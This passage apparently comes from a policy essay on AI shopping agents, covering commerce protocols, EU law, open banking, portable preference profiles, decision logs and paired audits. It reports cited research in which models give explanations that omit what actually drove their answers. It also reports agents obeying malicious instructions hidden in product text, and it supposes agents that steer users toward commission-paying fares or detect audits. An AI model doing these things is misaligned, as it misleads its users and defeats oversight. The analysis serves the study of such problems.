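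Shops and AI companies have meanwhile built an official way for outside agents to place orders. In September 2025, OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format that agents can use to open, change and pay for an order. The agent sends the shop a list of items and an address, and the shop replies with the total, the tax and the delivery options. Once the user approves, the agent sends a payment token, which replaces the card number and works only at that shop and up to a set amount. The shop charges the token and remains the legal seller, so it also handles returns.

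In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. A shop publishes a file at a standard address on its website that lists what agents can do there and how they can pay. The agent provides a similar description of itself, and the two use the functions they both support. If a purchase needs a decision that the agent can't make, the shop can send back a link that takes the customer to its checkout.

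That last feature could reduce silent defaults. For example, an airline could decline to complete a booking until the passenger had personally chosen between a refundable and a non-refundable ticket. But the airline could also use the link to bring the passenger back to its own pages, where it sells seats and insurance. Under either protocol, the agent can choose only from the options the seller sends, so if the airline's reply omits the fare with a free suitcase, the agent cannot ask for it.

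Anyone may read both standards and write software that follows them, but the companies that started them lead their development. OpenAI and Stripe were the founding maintainers of one, while Google and its retail partners designed the other. Shoppers and the developers of free agents like OpenClaw have no say in either standard. Yet the format determines what information an agent can receive. If it has no field for the commission a seller pays, no agent can report that commission to its user.

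Open standards don't guarantee access either. A shop that adopts a protocol can still choose which agents to serve, and an AI company chooses which shops appear in its product. A merchant that wants to sell inside Google's AI services needs an account with Google and Google's approval. Payment providers can also restrict access, since an agent needs someone to issue tokens that shops will accept. Similarly, anyone can run an email server under the public standards, but large providers may treat messages from an unknown server as spam.

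A user-owned agent could therefore follow either protocol perfectly and still be refused by every shop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, would let agents sign their requests with a cryptographic key so that shops could tell them from malicious bots. This solves Amazon's problem of identifying agents, but Visa decides which agents to vouch for.

### Walled gardens and a web of agents

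*The Agentic Economy* (2025), by David Rothschild, Markus Mobius and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, describes a hypothetical market in which assistant agents act for consumers and service agents act for businesses. Interactions are unscripted if the agents can handle requests that nobody programmed in advance, and unrestricted if any assistant can deal with any business. Better models and shared formats can make interactions unscripted, but whether they are unrestricted depends on companies and governments.

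The commerce protocols have done more to let shopping assistants ask sellers flexible questions than to open sellers to all assistants. For example, an assistant might be able to ask an airline whether a cello counts as hand luggage, which booking forms don't cover, while the airline accepts questions only from assistants it has approved.

Rothschild and colleagues contrast agentic walled gardens with an open web of agents. In a walled garden, a company decides which agents can meet on its service, much as Apple decides which apps to allow in its App Store. In an open web of agents, an assistant can contact any business's agent, as a browser can request any public page. The owner of a walled garden can check for fraud and settle disputes, but it can also charge for entry and favour its own products. An open web gives newcomers a chance to compete, but its users need another way to find good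 sellers and avoid dishonest ones.

The choice between a walled garden and an open web affects silent defaults, because in a walled garden the operator sets one before the agent starts work. If the Lisbon traveller's assistant can reach only the airlines in its operator's programme, she may never learn which airlines the operator excluded. On an open web, the assistant would have to narrow the options itself. The Magentic Marketplace experiment suggests that some assistants would do this badly, since several made worse choices when given longer lists.

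Microsoft sells its own assistants and would benefit from access to other companies' services, so its researchers' sympathy for openness matches their employer's interest. The distinction doesn't depend on that sympathy, though. The two outcomes can also coexist. For example, Shopify's merchants may sell to several companies' agents through an open format while Amazon deals with none of them.

### What European law requires

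Of existing laws, the European Union's Digital Markets Act comes closest to requiring platforms to admit competitors' software. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' services work with the same hardware and software features that its own services use, free of charge. The gatekeeper may take security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

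Article 6(7) is of little use against a marketplace. Its main duty covers features that a company controls through a designated operating system or virtual assistant. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, listed Amazon's marketplace and advertising business but no company's virtual assistant. A second sentence in the article extends the duty to "software features" that aren't part of the operating system, if the gatekeeper uses them for services offered with, or in support of, its core service. Someone could argue that this covers a shop's ordering system, but a court would have to read it very generously to find a general right to send in an agent.

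Another provision, Article 6(12), does require fair terms of access, but only for businesses that use designated app stores, search engines and social networks, not marketplaces. Legislators evidently worried more about how a marketplace treats its sellers than about whether customers may use outside agents there.

The article has practical effect for phones. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI services, and gave itself six months to finish. It wanted those services to be able to use the same phone features as Gemini, Google's own assistant, and just as effectively. In a similar decision in March 2025, the Commission told Apple in detail how to open iPhone features such as notifications and device pairing to other companies' watches and headphones.

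This duty could help an independent agent reach a shop's app. If Gemini can open an airline's app and fill in a booking, a competing assistant on the same phone should be able to do the same. But the duty binds only Google, so the airline could still refuse the assistant, just as an internet provider's duty of net neutrality doesn't bind the websites it carries.

General competition law might fill part of the gap. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an Italian app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to other companies can break the law by refusing access to another, even if that company could survive without it. The dominant company can justify a refusal if access would endanger security or is technically impossible, and it may be able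 to charge a fair fee for access.

By analogy, a dominant marketplace that opened an ordering interface to OpenAI's agents might need a good reason to refuse Meta's. A marketplace that admitted no outside agents would face less legal risk, because the ruling concerned a platform already open to outsiders. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to stay closed. Competition cases are also slow, although regulators can issue interim orders. In December 2025, for example, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing AI chatbots out of WhatsApp's business service.

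European contract law may instead let platforms keep outside agents out. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects an airline's data, the EU's database law doesn't stop the airline from using its website's terms to restrict a price-comparison site. Compulsory access is even less likely under American law, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that a business may generally choose whom to deal with. Senator Warner's draft bill would change this for large platforms.

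### What open banking required of banks

European banks have already had to let in software that competes with their own. Before 2018, some budgeting and payment apps asked customers for their online banking passwords and logged in as them. Banks objected that they couldn't tell these apps from thieves, and the companies behind the apps replied that banks wanted to keep out competitors. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018, gave customers a right to use such apps, subject to conditions.

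Suppose a traveller pays an airline from her bank account through a payment app. The app must hold a licence or registration from a financial regulator, and it identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate. The bank asks her for two kinds of proof of identity, such as a fingerprint and possession of her phone. Her approval applies to a specific amount and a specific payee, so the app can't change a €140 payment to the airline into a €165 payment to somebody else. If the bank provides a modern interface, she can approve the payment on the bank's page without giving the app her password.

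The bank can't require the app to sign a contract first. It must treat a payment made through the app like one the customer made herself, unless it has objective reasons not to, and its interface for apps must be as fast and reliable as the one its customers use. It may block an app over suspected fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the block and its reasons to the regulator. Under these rules, apps no longer need to disguise themselves, because identifying themselves gives them a right of access instead of making them easier to refuse.

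If someone makes a payment from a customer's account without her permission, her bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, even if the payment went through the app. The bank can recover the money from the app's operator if the operator was at fault, and the operator must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. The customer therefore doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake, whereas she might have to if an independent agent booked the wrong hotel.

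| Issue | Open banking | An equivalent for purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The app presents a certificate tied to its licence | The agent names its operator and proves it with a key |
| Consent | The customer allows access to an account or a payment | The customer allows the agent to see prices, place orders, or both |
| Authentication | The bank checks the customer with two kinds of evidence | The shop checks the customer and issues a limited token |
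| Refusal | Only for objective reasons, which the bank reports | Only for recorded reasons, which a regulator can review |
| Liability | The bank refunds first, then claims from whoever was at fault | The shop refunds first, then claims from the agent's operator |

The rule in the last row works well when the customer never authorised an order, but it doesn't help when the agent makes a poor choice within the authority she gave it. If she approves a €165 payment to the airline, the bank has no reason to ask whether a €140 flight would have suited her better. Open banking makes an agent answerable for whether a payment was authorised, which is much easier to check than whether the purchase was a good one.

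Britain has gone slightly further towards advance approval. Its largest banks must let customers set limits once, such as a maximum for each payment and each month, and then let an app move money between the customer's own accounts without asking again. A shop could accept similar limits from an agent. These would limit the damage from a bad default, but the agent could still make a bad choice within them, as it could under the €200 limit on the Lisbon flight.

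### What open banking achieved

The results depended heavily on how governments enforced the right. Britain required its nine largest banks to pay for a common standard and a body to run it. That body counted over 15 million users in July 2025, seven and a half years after the launch. But adoption was slow, and many people use the system only because a tax office or lender offers it as a way to pay or prove income.

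The EU left more of the design to the banks, and their interfaces varied widely. In 2020 the European Banking Authority had to explain which practices counted as illegal obstacles. Some banks made customers prove their identity more often than necessary or type their account number by hand. Each extra step gave customers a reason to give up, though none amounted to a refusal. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a list of forbidden obstacles and a dashboard where customers could see and withdraw the permissions they had given.

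A marketplace would have many more ways than a bank to obstruct an agent, because an order involves sizes, sellers, delivery slots, discounts and return conditions, while a bank transfer consists mostly of an amount and a payee. A shop could give agents correct prices but omit coupons or show slower delivery. A useful mandate would therefore require platforms to show an agent the same offers its user would see on the same day. Regulators could test this by sending an agent and a person to the same page.

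The comparison with open banking is limited because customers have a strong claim to their own bank records, whereas a shop's catalogue and reviews belong to the shop or its sellers. Finance also had licences and regulators long before open banking, and retail has nothing similar. These differences favour a narrow duty that applies only to the largest marketplaces and covers only what a customer can already do there: see prices and stock, place an order and follow it up.

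### Security and cost

A mandate that covered only licensed agents would protect independent agents from platforms but shut out user-owned ones, which users control most fully. Under the EU's directive, a company that only starts payments for other people needs at least €50,000 of initial capital. Meta and OpenAI could easily meet that condition, but a person who runs OpenClaw at home could not.

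There is a case for a lighter rule for people who automate their own shopping, because they put mainly their own money at risk. The shop could check the customer instead of the agent, set a low spending limit and slow down excessive requests. Criminals could pose as such customers, but limiting each verified customer would contain much of the damage, because a thief would need a separate real identity for every account.

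Identification doesn't make an agent safe. Certified software can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a product description, as the models in the Magentic Marketplace tests sometimes did. An agent's operator may also misuse the data it collects. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, two Comet users sued Perplexity in November 2026, claiming the browser recorded the address of every website they visited even after they had switched off that collection. The claim is unproven. If true, it would support rules on what agents may collect, but not leaving enforcement to Amazon, which couldn't see what Comet recorded on other companies' sites.

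Platforms should be able to shut out an agent at once if it is draining accounts or ordering goods by mistake. The dispute is about what happens after the block. Under open banking, the company that imposes a block has to give its reasons to someone else. Amazon hasn't had to do this with Muse. Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon has published no evidence for its complaint about how Muse handles login details. No independent party seems to have checked Meta's assurances either.

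Cost is also a fair objection, because agents can look at far more pages than people do. If each page costs a travel marketplace a tenth of a cent to produce and an agent reads 400 before deciding, the search costs the marketplace €0.40. If only one search in ten leads to a booking, the cost is €4 per booking, which would consume the marketplace's entire margin on fare A. An interface that returned 400 fares in one reply could cost much less. A limit on requests, or a small charge above a free allowance, could also reduce the cost. Any charge would need supervision, because when US regulators let the airlines' reservation systems set their own uniform fees, the fees averaged about double the cost.

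Amazon says it also had to build new systems to filter Comet's traffic out of its advertising figures, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If agents identified themselves, Amazon would avoid most of that expense. It would still lose advertising revenue when software does the shopping, and it took in roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025. That loss isn't a cost of serving agents, and if a regulator let Amazon recover it through access fees, users would be paying to avoid advertisements. Without such fees, though, Amazon might charge sellers more or raise prices, and customers who never use an agent would then bear some of the cost.

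## Preference profiles that users can carry between agents

An agent that has access to every shop still needs information about what its user wants, and a newly installed one has to request or infer it. A preference profile is a record of a user's standing preferences and limits that an agent can read. Users who keep their own profiles can switch agents without building a new one, and they leave fewer decisions to the agent's operator.

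### A profile for air travel

The traveller to Lisbon might write a profile with four kinds of entry: hard limits, ranked preferences, trade-off rates and rules for when the agent should ask.

| Kind of entry | Sample entry | Gap it closes in the Lisbon request | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Never book the airline that lost my suitcase | Airline, in part | Which of the other airlines to fly |
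| Hard limit | Every ticket must include a cabin suitcase | Suitcase | Whether this trip needs a larger one |
| Hard limit | Pay only with my debit card | Card | Nothing |
| Ranked preference | Aisle seat, then window, then middle | Seat | Whether an aisle seat is worth a fee |
| Ranked preference | The airline's own site, then a travel agency | Seller | How much extra to pay the airline for the same seat |
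| Trade-off rate | €15 for each hour saved, door to door | Departure airport | How long the agent thinks each journey takes |
| Trade-off rate | Up to €20 more for a refundable ticket | Refundability | Trips she is unusually likely to cancel |
| Rule on asking | Ask for the return date if I haven't given one | None until she answers | The return date |

An agent would first drop any flight that breaks a hard limit, then use the trade-off rates to make the remaining prices comparable. Suppose a flight from Orly costs €140, and one from Beauvais costs €120 but adds two hours to the trip. At her rate of €15 an hour, the extra time adds €30 to the Beauvais fare, bringing it to €150, so the agent picks Orly. It would pick Beauvais only if she valued her time at less than €10 an hour. A ranking of airports wouldn't be enough to make this choice, because the agent couldn't tell from it whether Orly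 is worth €20 more to her or €200 more.

Rates also make steering harder to excuse. Fare C in the earlier example costs €25 more than fare A. If its only advantage is saving her 20 minutes, that is worth €5 at her rate, so an agent that picks C contradicts the rate she wrote down. The rule "at most €20 above the cheapest" also excludes C, but it would do so even if C saved her three hours.

These entries don't tell the agent where to look, though she could add a rule that it must search all three airports.

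A profile also doesn't give an agent authority to spend. *me.md*, an open format for a personal file that any agent can read, states that the file isn't permission to act without confirmation.

### Where the profile could live

AI companies already let users copy an assistant's memory to a competitor. Older projects, such as Tim Berners-Lee's Solid, give each person a data store that applications can access. The proposed Human Context Protocol would put a layer between the user's stored preferences and every assistant that tries to read them.

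| Design | Who stores the data | Who may read it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory export and import | The old operator and the new one, each with its own copy | Each operator, under its own privacy terms | Whatever the old assistant leaves out, and patterns it has learned |
| Solid | A host the user picks, or the user's own server | Applications the user has allowed in | Records that shops never put in the store, and their learned patterns |
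| Human Context Protocol | A memory service the user picks | Assistants with permission, which receive only the relevant entries | Shops' learned patterns, and copies that assistants have already made |

Moving memory between assistants is still crude. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, users paste a prompt into the old assistant asking it to list everything it has stored about them, then paste the answer into Claude. Willison (2026) pointed out that the feature "is a prompt", so it depends on the old assistant giving a complete answer. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so a shopper's preference for aisle seats could be lost.

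Google's Gemini accepts a similar pasted list, or an archive of old chats. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. A user who moves her history to escape another company's control therefore gives Google the same material. In April 2026 Google didn't offer the import feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

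An assistant's memory is also a poor substitute for a profile its user wrote. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers judged that 84% of the memories rested directly on what the user had said, while the rest had weaker support. Someone who exports such a memory so that a new company's agent can buy her flights may disclose her anxieties as well as her seat preference.

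Notes can also lose information when another model takes over. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) describes a test in which two small open-weight models recorded 48 invented histories and then answered questions from each other's records. When the records were facts in fixed fields, switching the model that wrote them changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 points in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. These effects partly cancelled, so the average loss didn't pass the researchers' five-point threshold. The result depended mostly on how much the first model had written down.

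This favours fixed fields for entries such as "cabin suitcase: yes". It also gives users a reason to keep their old receipts and conversations. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair poor notes using only the notes, they never restored 90% of the new model's normal performance. With the original history, they did so in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. Larger models may write better notes, but they can't recover facts that weren't saved.

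A Solid store solves the ownership problem more cleanly. The user decides which applications may read or write each part, and can later withdraw permission. But Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a meeting at Stanford, attributes the slow adoption of such stores to the difficulty of hosting them and the small number of applications that use them. It adds that people won't keep adding data to a store by hand. An airline also has no obvious reason to write a passenger's bookings into one.

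In *Robust AI Personalization Controls*, Shah, South and colleagues (2025) proposed the Human Context Protocol to make preferences easier to express and share. Users can state their preferences in ordinary language, and an assistant sees only what it has permission to see. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* describes a server with three tools, which let an assistant learn how the preferences are organised, search them and update them. For the Lisbon flight, the server might return the suitcase rule and the hourly rate but not the user's medical history. A log would show her which agents had read which entries.

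She could then cancel one agent's access and give it to its replacement. Cancelling would stop the old agent from reading anything new but couldn't erase what it had already copied. The protocol has a prototype, but a profile is useful only if many agents can read it. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) noted in *Protocols and Power* that no standard had emerged for what a memory server should offer or how users should give consent. The Global Memory Workshop, which Amazon's cloud business helped organise, concedes that established companies have little incentive to agree on a standard.

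### What a platform has learned but can't easily hand over

None of these designs transfers everything a platform knows. Many recommendation systems describe each user and each product with a list of numbers, which they learn from millions of purchases. A simple system predicts how much a user will like a product by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the product's corresponding number and adding the results. If a user's numbers are (2, −1) and a suitcase's are (3, 1), the score is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5.

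A user who exported (2, −1) would gain almost nothing, because the pair is meaningless without the numbers for every product, and the system has no written record that she likes light suitcases. A language model trained on her chats presents a similar problem, since training may have changed billions of numbers slightly without producing a sentence about her that she could copy.

A user can take her purchase history to a new agent and let it look for patterns. That agent won't have data on what millions of similar customers bought, but it can combine her records from several shops. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* describes an agent that collects each platform's offers and reranks them using the user's current goal and her history across all the platforms.

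Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, tested this idea with 15 people who downloaded their own data. An agent tried to pick the products they later bought on Amazon from lists that also contained 40 decoys. Given only their Amazon history, it put at least one real purchase in its top five 86.6% of the time. Adding their Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90%. The gain was larger for YouTube videos outside people's usual interests, with the share they wanted to watch rising from 45.3% to 58.3%.

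The extra data helped, but the agent with only Amazon data was a language model reading an export, not Amazon's own recommendation system. The test therefore doesn't show that a user's agent can beat Amazon's. Predicting what people will buy is also a doubtful goal for a purchasing agent, because people may regret some of what they buy.

### What European law lets users take

A user needs no legal right to move a profile she wrote herself, because she already has the file. The law matters for the records an agent could use to draft a profile.

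Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain personal data they have "provided" to a company, in a format that software can read. They can also have the company send the data directly to another company where this is technically feasible. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, which covers most online shopping.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), from a body of European data protection authorities, interpret "provided" fairly broadly. The term covers data that a company collects by observing someone use its service, such as a purchase history, but not what the company infers from that data. For example, someone can take the raw readings from her smart meter, but not the profile the company created by analysing them.

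If the traveller told ChatGPT that she prefers aisle seats, that statement is portable, but a conclusion ChatGPT drew from her questions, such as that she is afraid of flying, probably isn't. She may still be able to see the conclusion, because Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues' participants used this right to get their ChatGPT records. But Article 15 doesn't entitle her to the data in a form that another agent can use. The legal article *Tell me something new* warns that extending people's rights to inferred profiles could conflict with companies' trade secrets and other people's privacy.

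Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act goes further for gatekeepers. They must give users, and third parties the users authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to data that the users provided or generated by using the service. A European customer could therefore let an independent agent follow her Amazon orders as she makes them, instead of downloading an archive every few months. The Commission has also designated Booking.com, but the article does not cover an airline's own passenger records.

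The article doesn't mention inferred preferences. "Generated through the activity of the end user" plainly covers clicks and orders, but applying it to a score that the company's software calculated from them would strain the wording. Draft guidelines published in October 2025 on how the two laws fit together cover portability, according to Baker Botts' *EDPB and European Commission Issue Joint Guidelines*. Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reported that the Commission expected to finish them by the end of 2026. Even a generous reading would only help users get data out of the old service, because neither article requires a new agent to accept it.

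There seem to be no good public figures on how many people use these rights. The studies by Dash and Wang and their colleagues show that people can get useful exports, but their participants had agreed to take part in research. Britain's experience with open banking suggests that portability works better when an app fetches the data for a specific purpose and nobody has to download a file.

### Keeping the price limit from the seller

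A seller could use a profile to charge the profile's owner more. Suppose the airline flying from Orly learns that the traveller values an hour at €15. The Beauvais flight costs €120 and takes two hours longer, so the airline can raise its fare from €140 to just under €150 without losing her. If no other flight suits her and the airline knows her €200 limit, it can charge almost €200.

The obvious protection is selective disclosure, showing each company only the entries it needs. The airline needs her name and has to know about her suitcase, but it doesn't need her hourly rate or spending limit, because her agent can request every Friday fare from Paris to Lisbon and do the arithmetic itself.

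This works only if the agent reading the profile is separate from the seller. If she gives the full profile to the airline's agent, the airline has it too. She could instead give that agent only her seat and suitcase preferences, then use her own agent to compare its offer with others. A marketplace's agent is also a risk, even if the marketplace doesn't set the fares, because it can use her limit to decide which offers she sees.

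Her agent may also reveal the rate by its behaviour. If it repeatedly accepts the faster flight at €149 and refuses it at €151, an airline that recognises her account can work out roughly what two hours are worth to her. This would take many similar purchases, so it is a bigger problem for weekly groceries than for an annual holiday.

Some customers would gain from disclosing the most they would pay. An airline with empty seats might offer a €100 fare to someone who can show that she won't pay more. But if all the thrifty customers showed their limits, the airline could assume that everyone else was willing to pay more, and raise their fares. Selective disclosure would then protect customers who kept their limits private only if competing airlines kept fares down or the law stopped sellers from basing prices on whether a customer had disclosed her limit.

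### Stale entries and earlier steering

Preferences change. A student who is willing to wait in Beauvais for three hours to save €15 may feel differently once she has a job and a baby. The Global Memory Workshop recommends recording when and where each entry came from, and keeping what the user declared separate from what a model inferred. An agent could also ask her to confirm the hourly rate once a year. If an entry is wrong, she can read and correct it, which is at least easier than fixing a wrong pattern inside a recommendation system.

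Earlier steering is harder to remove. If a marketplace's agent chose fare C for her five times because C pays it more, her history will show five flights with the same airline. A new agent might reasonably conclude that she likes that airline and keep booking it, although it earns nothing from the choice. Order histories record what people bought but usually not the offers they never saw, so the new agent can't tell a preference from the effect of earlier steering.

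The agent should treat a pattern in past purchases as a guess, and ask the user before adding it to her profile. Asking "Do you prefer this airline, or would you switch to save €25?" would work better than asking whether she is happy with it. She may still sincerely prefer the airline after growing used to it. The profile should then respect her answer, since nobody can reconstruct what she would have wanted if she had not been steered toward it.

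### Getting people to write a profile and agents to follow it

Most people won't write out their trade-off rates. Only 25 of the 80 participants in Dash and colleagues' study had ever explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something, even though each had held at least 100 conversations. The researchers searched for words such as "remember", so they may have missed some requests.

An agent could build the profile gradually instead. When the traveller chooses Orly over a cheaper flight from Beauvais, the agent might offer to save "€15 an hour" as a rule, and she would only have to accept or correct it. But an operator that drafts the entries can slant them, much as Li's simulated shop slanted its questions. A consumer organisation could publish editable starting profiles, such as one for families and one for travellers on a tight budget. The user wouldn't have chosen the defaults in them, but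 she could read them, and the organisation wouldn't earn a commission on her flight.

Even a careful profile has no effect if the agent ignores it, but an agent should sometimes set a stored preference aside. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests how assistants use stored preferences by having a model decide whether a preference should dominate its answer, support it or play no part. A traveller who normally wants an aisle seat may want the window when she flies with a small child. If the agent applied every entry mechanically, she would have to rewrite her profile before each unusual trip.

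Hard limits shouldn't depend on a language model's judgement. A short conventional program can remove the excluded airline and add the suitcase fee before the model sees the offers, and it can refuse any payment above €200. It can also calculate the cost of the extra hours to Beauvais. A user who runs her own agent can install such a program, but a customer of a platform-owned agent has to trust the operator to do so or check the agent's choices afterwards.

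## How to find out whose interests a default served

A customer who wants to check an agent's choice usually has only a receipt. The receipt for fare C would show a Friday flight to Lisbon for €165, but not the cheaper fare A or how much more the marketplace earned by booking C.

A default is answerable if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent or its operator records it.
2. The user can see the record.
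3. Somebody can test the choice against the user's interests.
4. If the choice was wrong, somebody corrects it and compensates the user.

The passenger who won his case against Air Canada had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which the tribunal could compare with the airline's policy. If the chatbot had instead booked him on a slightly worse flight without telling him, he would have had no similar evidence to show the tribunal.

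### What a decision log should contain

A decision log is a record that an agent writes while it works, showing how it reached a purchase. For the Lisbon flight it might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request and profile | "A return flight to Lisbon on Friday, under €200", with the preference profile as it stood that day |
| Software | Versions of the model and of the operator's standing instructions |
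| Sellers searched | Flights from Charles de Gaulle and Orly; Beauvais not searched; one travel agency refused access |
| Options considered | A at €140, B at €150 and C at €165, with baggage and refund terms |
| Gaps filled | Suitcase: from the profile. Refund rule: the agent's guess. Airports: the operator's default |
| Operator's payment on each option | A €4, B €10, C €25 |
| Choice and approval | C; the user approved it after seeing C alone |
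| Stated reason | "Better departure time" |

The log has to record what the operator would have earned from the offers it rejected, as well as what it earned from the one it chose. If it listed only the €25 from fare C, a reader couldn't tell whether A would have earned the operator just as much. The payment field should also cover indirect income. Otherwise, an operator could truthfully enter "no commission" for an airline that had just bought a large advertising campaign from it.

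An operator might also want to edit an embarrassing log. To guard against this, it could send an outside body a fingerprint of each log at the time of purchase. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log's contents, so any later change to the log would produce a different code.

British regulators have heard calls for similar logs. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) advises retailers to record what their agents did, what permissions they had and which organisation was responsible for each step. Such a record would help settle who booked fare C, but it wouldn't show that fare A existed.

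The agent's stated reason is the least reliable field in the log. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes a test in which models saw sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may report such influences more often, but a reader of the log can't easily tell whether they do.

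"Better departure time" could therefore be the real reason for choosing C, or a respectable excuse for following an instruction to favour partner airlines. Keeping everything the agent read is safer, because someone can then rerun the choice with one detail changed. With a hosted model, the rerun has to happen fairly soon, because the supplier may withdraw that version.

### Whether people act on disclosure

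Few users would read a log like this. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. People are more likely to read a short notice at the moment of purchase, but they can misunderstand it.

In 2004 James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the US Federal Trade Commission asked more than 500 recent mortgage customers to compare loans. About 90% identified the cheaper loan when nothing drew attention to the broker's pay. Only about two-thirds did when the cheaper loan was the broker's and came with a statement of the broker's pay. Customers apparently treated that pay as an extra cost, although the total price already included it. If an independent agent had to disclose its commission but a marketplace's agent didn't have to disclose its margin,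 users might similarly avoid the better deal.

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 when the guesser did. The guessers discounted the advice, but by too little, so they did worse with disclosure than without it. Perhaps the advisers felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate. The people who write a purchasing agent's instructions may reason the same way.

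Warnings also had little effect in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, while comparison tables worked well in the flight tests by Maier and colleagues. A traveller who reads "A similar flight costs €25 less" can choose that flight, but one who reads "We earn €25 on this flight" still has to work out what to do about it.

Disclosure is probably more useful to people who study agents for a living than to individual customers. A journalist or consumer group could examine thousands of logs that users volunteered and find a pattern that no single customer would notice.

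### How a paired audit works

In a paired audit, the auditor gives an agent identical requests but swaps which offer pays the agent's operator. Suppose the auditor creates two flights to Lisbon that suit the traveller equally well, one on an airline called North and the other on South. North pays the operator €20 in half the runs, and South does in the other half. The auditor keeps the prices and times the same throughout and shuffles the order of the offers in every run. If the payments have no influence, the agent should pick North about equally often in each half.

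Agents vary from one run to the next, so the auditor needs enough runs to distinguish steering from chance. The approximate number in each half, or arm, of the test is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of runs in which the agent picks North in each arm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so an auditor should plan for about 390 runs per arm. A rise to 70% would need 93 runs per arm, and a rise to 55% nearly 1,600.

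Swapping the payments takes far fewer runs than removing them. If a payment raises an airline's share from 50% to 55%, an auditor who compares paid runs with unpaid ones has to detect a gap of five points. With swapped payments, North gets 55% in one arm and 45% in the other, so the gap is ten points and about 390 runs per arm are again enough. At WildClawBench's $1.29 a task, both arms together would cost about $1,000.

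The auditor must swap everything that comes with the payment, because a model may respond more to an airline's sponsored status than to the size of the commission. If the operator calls North a partner in both arms of the test, moving the €20 commission to South may not change the result, and a biased agent would pass.

Even a clear result shows only that the payment affected the choice, not that anyone lost money, because the two flights were equally good. To measure harm, the auditor could make the flight linked to the payment €5, €15 and then €25 worse, and see when the agent stops choosing it.

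### Why outsiders struggle to run one

Personalisation makes an audit harder because a real agent's choice depends on the data it has about its user. The auditor needs matched accounts with believable histories, and the accounts stop matching as soon as one of them buys something. An average can also hide a group of customers who fare worse. If payments shift the agent's choices by ten percentage points for half of its users and not at all for the rest, the average shift is five points, and detecting it takes four times as many runs as detecting a ten-point shift. The auditor could test the groups separately, but would first have to guess which customers the agent treats differently.

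An operator may also recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An account that requests the same flight 390 times and never buys it would be easier to detect than an emissions test, so auditors would have to spread their requests over many accounts and make some real purchases.

The lack of payment data is a bigger obstacle. Outsiders can see that an agent chose the €165 fare, but they don't know which fares earn its operator money, and they can't switch the payments between fares to test whether the choice changes. At best, they can watch for changes over time, such as an airline's share of bookings rising in the week it joins a commission scheme. Waldfogel's study of Amazon's rankings used timing in this way, but it relied on a public event, and most commission agreements are private.

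A proper paired audit therefore needs the operator's cooperation or an authority that can compel it. The European Commission may gain some of the powers needed. National Law Review's *The Commission's Consumer Package* describes a November 2026 proposal that would let the Commission make test purchases, inspect companies on site and demand explanations of their algorithms. An inspector with access to a copy of the agent could run the North and South test in an afternoon.

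### The argument for a duty of loyalty

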